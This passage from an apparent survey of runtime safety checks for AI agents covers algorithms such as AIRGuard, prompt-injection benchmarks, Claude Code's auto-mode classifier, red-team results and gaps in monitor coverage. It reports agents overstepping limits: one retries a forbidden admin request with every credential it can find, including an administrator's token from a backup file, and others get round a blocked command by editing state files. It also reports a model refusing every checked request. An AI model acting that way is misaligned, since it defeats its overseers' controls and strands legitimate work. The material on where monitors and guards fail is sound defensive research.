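| 15 | Adds the entry to the log's fingerprint: new *r* = H(*r* ‖ H(entry)) | *r* changes |
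| 16 | Returns the action, or nothing if it was blocked, and the new *r* | Returns the email and the new *r* |

Li and colleagues call the algorithm illustrative, and a working system would have to fill some gaps. Line 15 changes *r* after every check, and *D* depends on *r*, so as written, each check makes every other agent's state token out of date. Agents working in parallel would constantly need new tokens. The algorithm also doesn't update budgets or label new data, so it can't keep a running total of payments without additional code.

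#### What it guarantees

Under certain assumptions, every critical action that runs has passed all the checks against the current constraints, permissions and labels. Once someone has published *r*, nobody can change an earlier log entry without detection. The assumptions are:

- Nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.
- Nobody can forge a signature.
- Every critical action goes through the algorithm.
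- Every active constraint has a test that never passes an effect the constraint forbids.
- Line 2 correctly identifies the action's effects.

Li and colleagues treat the last assumption as part of the one about tests, but it should be considered separately because the later checks depend on it. Suppose the email agent sends Dev a link that opens the contract. If line 2 describes the effect only as "an email containing a link", the label check and the constraint tests may all pass. The log would then contain a valid, signed record that makes the violation look compliant.

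When an action's effects are uncertain, Li and colleagues recommend making a repair, running the action in isolation or asking a person. This helps only when the software detects the uncertainty.

### The replay of AgentLeak

Li and colleagues tested a reduced version, CSG Lite, by replaying the AgentLeak runs that El Yagoubi and colleagues had recorded. CSG Lite checked each final output, memory write and message between agents against a disclosure policy, removed forbidden data and logged the decision. The table shows the share of runs with a leak in each place.

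| Condition | Final output | Messages | Shared memory | Anywhere | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% | 0 |
| Output filter | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 1,556 |
| CSG Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 19,916 |

Checking all three places reduced total exposure from 68.9% to 5.7%, while filtering only the output left it at 68.8%.

This was a replay of finished runs, so the agents could not react. In a live system, an agent that receives a message with missing data might fail, ask for the data again or get it another way. The similar filter from El Yagoubi and colleagues caused some tasks to fail. Each AgentLeak scenario also specifies which private fields the task needs, so a disclosure policy is much easier to write than it would be for most users.

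The replay also did not test delegation, because CSG Lite left out the permission checks in lines 4 and 5. The 5.7% figure is therefore evidence for checking internal messages and memory, not for the complete algorithm.

In a further experiment on the same recordings, Li and colleagues searched for policies that removed less permitted information. The strictest policy eliminated forbidden exposure but also removed all the information the final answers were allowed to contain. A more balanced policy kept all of that information and left forbidden exposure at 1.7%, compared with 32.8% for output filtering on this measure. These scores measure how much text survived, not whether agents could finish their work.

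### Four objections

Li and colleagues respond to four objections, including that many constraints are too vague to turn into a test. They reply that only constraints that decide whether a critical action may run need a testable form, and that people can judge the rest. This is reasonable, but it may leave people with a lot to judge. For example, most of the checkable policies in the ActPlane study lacked details a program would need.

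Another objection is that constraints can conflict or change. The reply is that the system should record which constraints are mandatory and which one it followed. The signed record has a priority field for this purpose, but the algorithm never uses it. Line 7 requires every active constraint to pass, so two conflicting constraints block the action. Blocking is safe when the proposed action is a deletion, but it can't settle a conflict between a duty to keep records and a duty to erase personal data.

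Critics may also worry that constant checks would make agents slow and rigid. Li and colleagues would apply strong checks only to critical steps, but these include typed commands, memory writes, delegation and sensitive tool calls, which make up much of a coding agent's work. They don't report how long the checks take, so the replay can't settle this objection.

The last objection is that Li and colleagues promise too much for the framework. They claim only that a system should preserve a critical constraint once someone has encoded it, and they acknowledge that software can miss effects, labels can be incomplete and attackers can compromise tools. Their claim is convincing, but others must still do the difficult work of choosing and encoding the constraints.

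### Varying how much authority to hand over

The permissions described so far either allow an action or don't. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) instead varies how much authority an agent hands over, using a number α between 0 and 1. At 0, the receiving agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the receiving agent's action with a standard one, which makes sense for dividing money between investments but not for deciding whether to send an email.

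A neural network chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each situation. The system then chooses an agent and a value of α that minimise

λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss,

while keeping the probability of a safe decision at or above 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. The network should learn to raise λ in riskier situations, such as when a patient's condition worsens, so that people keep more control. The system takes the definition of a safe decision as given, so it doesn't address how a constraint survives a handoff.

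Sun also divides responsibility along a chain of agents and states that the shares add up to one, but under the paper's formula they add up to the first agent's α. If two agents in a row each receive an α of 0.5, each has a share of 0.25, and the missing half presumably belongs to the agent that delegated the task. The paper describes planned experiments in medicine, finance and education but reports no results.

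## How well the checks hold up in testing and use

A check can stop every attack in a benchmark and still be a poor choice for an inbox, because it may also block harmless work or never see half of the agent's actions. To judge a check, a developer needs at least five measurements:

- Violations: how many forbidden actions took effect, with the check and without it. The count has to include actions that bypassed the check.
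- Task completion: how many tasks the agent finished correctly without breaking a constraint.
- False blocks: what share of permitted actions the check stopped, on the kind of work the agent will do.
- Delay: how much time the check adds, including the time people take to respond.
- Unfamiliar cases: how well the check works on cases that its designers did not choose.

AEGIS blocked 48 attacks that its designers picked, whereas StepGuard's 82% accuracy comes from recordings outside its training data. Defences tested only on fixed attacks tend to look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can adapt to the defence.

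### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent has *n* opportunities to break a constraint, such as *n* emails that it could delete without approval. Suppose also that at each opportunity, whatever has happened so far, the chance of a violation is at least *p*. The agent gets past one opportunity safely with a probability of at most 1 − *p*, past two with at most (1 − *p*)², and past all of them with at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

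P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is at least 63%.

Shen and colleagues prove a more general version and note that the agent's decisions don't have to be independent. But *p* has to be a minimum that applies at every opportunity, not an average. If one installation in a thousand breaks the constraint every time and the other 999 never do, the average rate is still 0.001, but the chance that a randomly chosen installation has a violation in 1,000 opportunities is 0.1%, not 63%. A violation also isn't inevitable just because the risk always stays above zero. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves at each opportunity, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 0.2%.

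By the same arithmetic, even a perfect test score can leave a substantial risk over many tasks. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 completed no task unsafely in 515 long-history runs. If the runs were independent, a true unsafe-completion rate of 0.58% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.58%, a user who resumed 100 such tasks would have a 44% chance of at least one unsafe completion. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 515 runs are 103 scenarios repeated five times.

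False blocks also add up over a long task. AEGIS wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless calls. If each call carries this risk independently, about 70% of 100-call tasks would have at least one false block (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰).

Independence matters here, and false blocks probably aren't independent. AEGIS's false blocks all involved one kind of database query, so they would cluster in the tasks that use it. Fewer tasks would be affected, but each would have more false blocks. An average of 1.2 per task could mean 12 in one task out of ten and none in the rest. Retries also break independence, since an agent that repeats a refused call will usually get the same refusal.

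### AIRGuard

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, present a guard based on the principle that anything an agent reads may inform its decisions, but only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. A document may describe a web address as an "audit" endpoint, for instance, but this doesn't entitle the agent to send files there. The guard handles each tool call in five steps:

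1. It translates the call into a standard form: the capability the call needs, its target, its expected effect, and the document or other resource that led the agent to propose it.
2. It compares the call with the agent's current authority, which specifies who granted it, to whom, for which actions and targets, and for how long. A web page can't grant authority. The authority for one step may be narrower than for the whole task, but never wider.
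3. For sensitive actions, it estimates the effects in advance, for example by inspecting a script to see whether it reads passwords. A bad estimate can lead to a stricter response, but a good one can't authorise an action that step 2 did not cover.
4. It chooses one of seven responses, which range from allowing the call to blocking it and include asking the user and running the action in isolation.
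5. It records the step, so that it can recognise sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

Qin and colleagues compared AIRGuard with two other runtime defences, ARGUS and MELON, on two benchmarks. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decision. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked; if the agent still proposes the same tool call, something it read is probably the cause. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in fields such as finance and law. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks that use add-on skills and helper files. The table averages the published results for four models.

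| Defence | DTAP-150: attacks succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed | AgentTrap: attacks succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 90.0% | 33.5% | 91.0% |
| ARGUS | 4.0% | 57.0% | 14.0% | 88.2% |
| MELON | 5.8% | 46.5% | 20.4% | 92.0% |
| AIRGuard | 3.5% | 75.3% | 6.9% | 88.0% |

On DTAP-150, the three defences stopped similar shares of attacks, but agents finished more ordinary work with AIRGuard, though they still lost about a sixth of it. On AgentTrap, AIRGuard's advantage was that it stopped more attacks.

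With GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap, more attacks succeeded with a defence than without one, which the averages don't show. There were 12 successful attacks without a defence, 17 with MELON and 20 with ARGUS. Chance could explain the difference, but a test needs an undefended baseline to detect it.

#### The same policy as text and as enforcement

Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini without enforcing it. On DTAP-150, attack success fell from 22% to 17%, and the completion rate stayed at 86%. With 100 attacks, that drop could be due to chance. With the full guard, attack success fell to 4% and completion to 75%. The full guard also inspects scripts and keeps a record of earlier steps, so enforcing the policy's wording alone might achieve less.

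*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026) makes a similar comparison for four coding agents. With a neutral instruction file and no enforced gate, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. Where there was a gate, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. Most runs therefore provide no evidence of whether the gate works. In one exception, an agent made a forbidden administrative request seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused each time, whereas a written rule would have depended on the agent giving up. The agent described the attempts in its final message.

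#### Why attacks still succeeded

With the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks got past AIRGuard. In 11 of them, the guard did not identify the decisive action as dangerous. ARGUS let 43 through. In 22 of these, it blocked part of the attack but the agent still completed it, and in 19 ARGUS never intervened. Qin and colleagues conclude that improving how AIRGuard judges individual actions matters more than intercepting more of them.

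Some of AIRGuard's low attack success rate may come from agents that couldn't do the job at all. In one published case, an attack was meant to make the agent produce an authoritative ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading the supplier list but then allowed it to read seven related documents, and the agent produced no ranking. This counts as a successful defence in the benchmark, although AIRGuard blocked an ordinary read rather than the harmful output.

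### The automatic permission check in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that replaces most requests for the user's approval. File reads and edits inside the project folder run without this check. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in tool results and the agent's own arguments can't influence its decision. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no, and a second stage reasons about the calls that the first one flags.

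| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user wanted. If errors were independent, about a third of tasks with 100 checked calls would have at least one false block at a false-block rate of 0.4%, and practically all would at 8.5%. A false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent gets the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user to decide.

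With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out violations that nobody noticed, since it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking for a tidier set of code changes, but hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

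#### Comparison with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

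People working on their own projects may be more careful than testers, who have little to lose when the project isn't theirs. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests while rejecting 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that many people don't read the individual requests.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In auto mode, 2.4% of flagged sessions included a harmful action at production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% with manual approval. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

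#### Attacks from outside testers

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with altered recordings of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Few checks in this field have been tested this way.

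A second company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and suggested also testing with malicious software packages. Trajectory Labs' results are more informative about the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

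### When nobody has stated the limit

Automatic checks do much worse when a request doesn't make its limits clear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 system-administration prompts with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. Its auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure.

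Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that store the system's state. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

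Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded the agents' proposed actions and resubmitted them to the checkers, with the original request and with an added sentence that stated the limits.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
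|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files from a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership in the request.

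It is debatable whether approving such a deletion is the checker's mistake. By Anthropic's standard it is, because the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. But a checker that hasn't been given the limit can't distinguish the user's files from a colleague's, so making it stricter blocks more deletions of both. The same problem would arise if compaction had removed a constraint from the checker's input.

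The results also vary between repetitions. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

#### Stronger models and more information

A stronger model did not reduce the number of misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but this was because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks, which the miss count leaves out, rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

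Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure and found that giving the checker tool results helped only when the limits were stated explicitly. Tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% with stated limits, but left it about the same when no limits were stated (58% and 62%). The checker may need an earlier tool result to judge a command. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker has to learn from an earlier result whose job it is.

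This conflicts with Anthropic's design, which withholds tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it saw the tool results and the agent's messages. A harness might avoid the conflict by looking up the owner in a trusted record and passing only the owner's identity to the classifier.

Another weakness of Codex's checker is that it weighs authority against risk. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but still approved 16. For 15 of those, its explanation mentioned the action's small scale, limited scope or reversibility. A user who says "only my files" has not made an exception for small deletions, so Yang and colleagues recommend that the approval rules specify when a lack of authority is enough to block an action.

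The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would write less precise sentences, and Yang and colleagues did not test how much those would help.

### Checks that were present but didn't stop the agent

A monitor can detect violations only in the traffic it receives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If a monitor covers 75% of the traffic and catches 90% of the violations in it, it catches about 68% of all violations, assuming they are equally common in the unmonitored traffic.

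Detection can also succeed without preventing much. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started a review three minutes later, but the run didn't end until 2.5 hours after that. A faster detector could have saved at most 15 minutes. If an agent can do lasting damage during such a delay, the harness has to pause the run when the monitor flags it and let a person decide whether to resume.

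Outsiders have also questioned the evidence for Anthropic's internal safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on what the models could not yet do and gave the safeguards less credit. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them once they saw examples that the company had left out of the public version. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's evidence but did not test its monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and redacted nothing.

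Error rates measured on current agents may not hold for later ones. Based on its pre-release tests of models, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

### Blocking an action and finishing the task

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues warned that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely, although their main evidence was a single study. The tests by Yang and colleagues support the warning. Under the original requests, Claude Code left forbidden changes behind in 13 of 128 tasks, about 10%, and reached the correct result in 25%. The remaining tasks, about 65%, ended without a forbidden change but also without the right result, so a test that counted only violations would score them as successes.

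The agents did far better when the request told them the limits. In 384 new runs with the limits included, the share of correct results rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. None of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in these runs, so the improvement can't have come from better blocking. Blocking partly explains Qwen Code's lower score, because the agent kept trying to write to its memory files, was refused and left tasks unfinished.

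Agent-C and STAR-Guard avoided such losses with most of the tested agents, probably because they supply the missing constraint, make an automatic repair or let the agent try again instead of just refusing.

The harm from an unfinished task depends on where the agent stops. If a check stops an agent from deleting an email it wasn't approved to delete, the inbox stays untidy and the owner loses a little time. But if an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and a check blocks it after it has switched off the old one, the customers have no working service until someone steps in. This can happen even if every earlier action was permitted and the block was correct.
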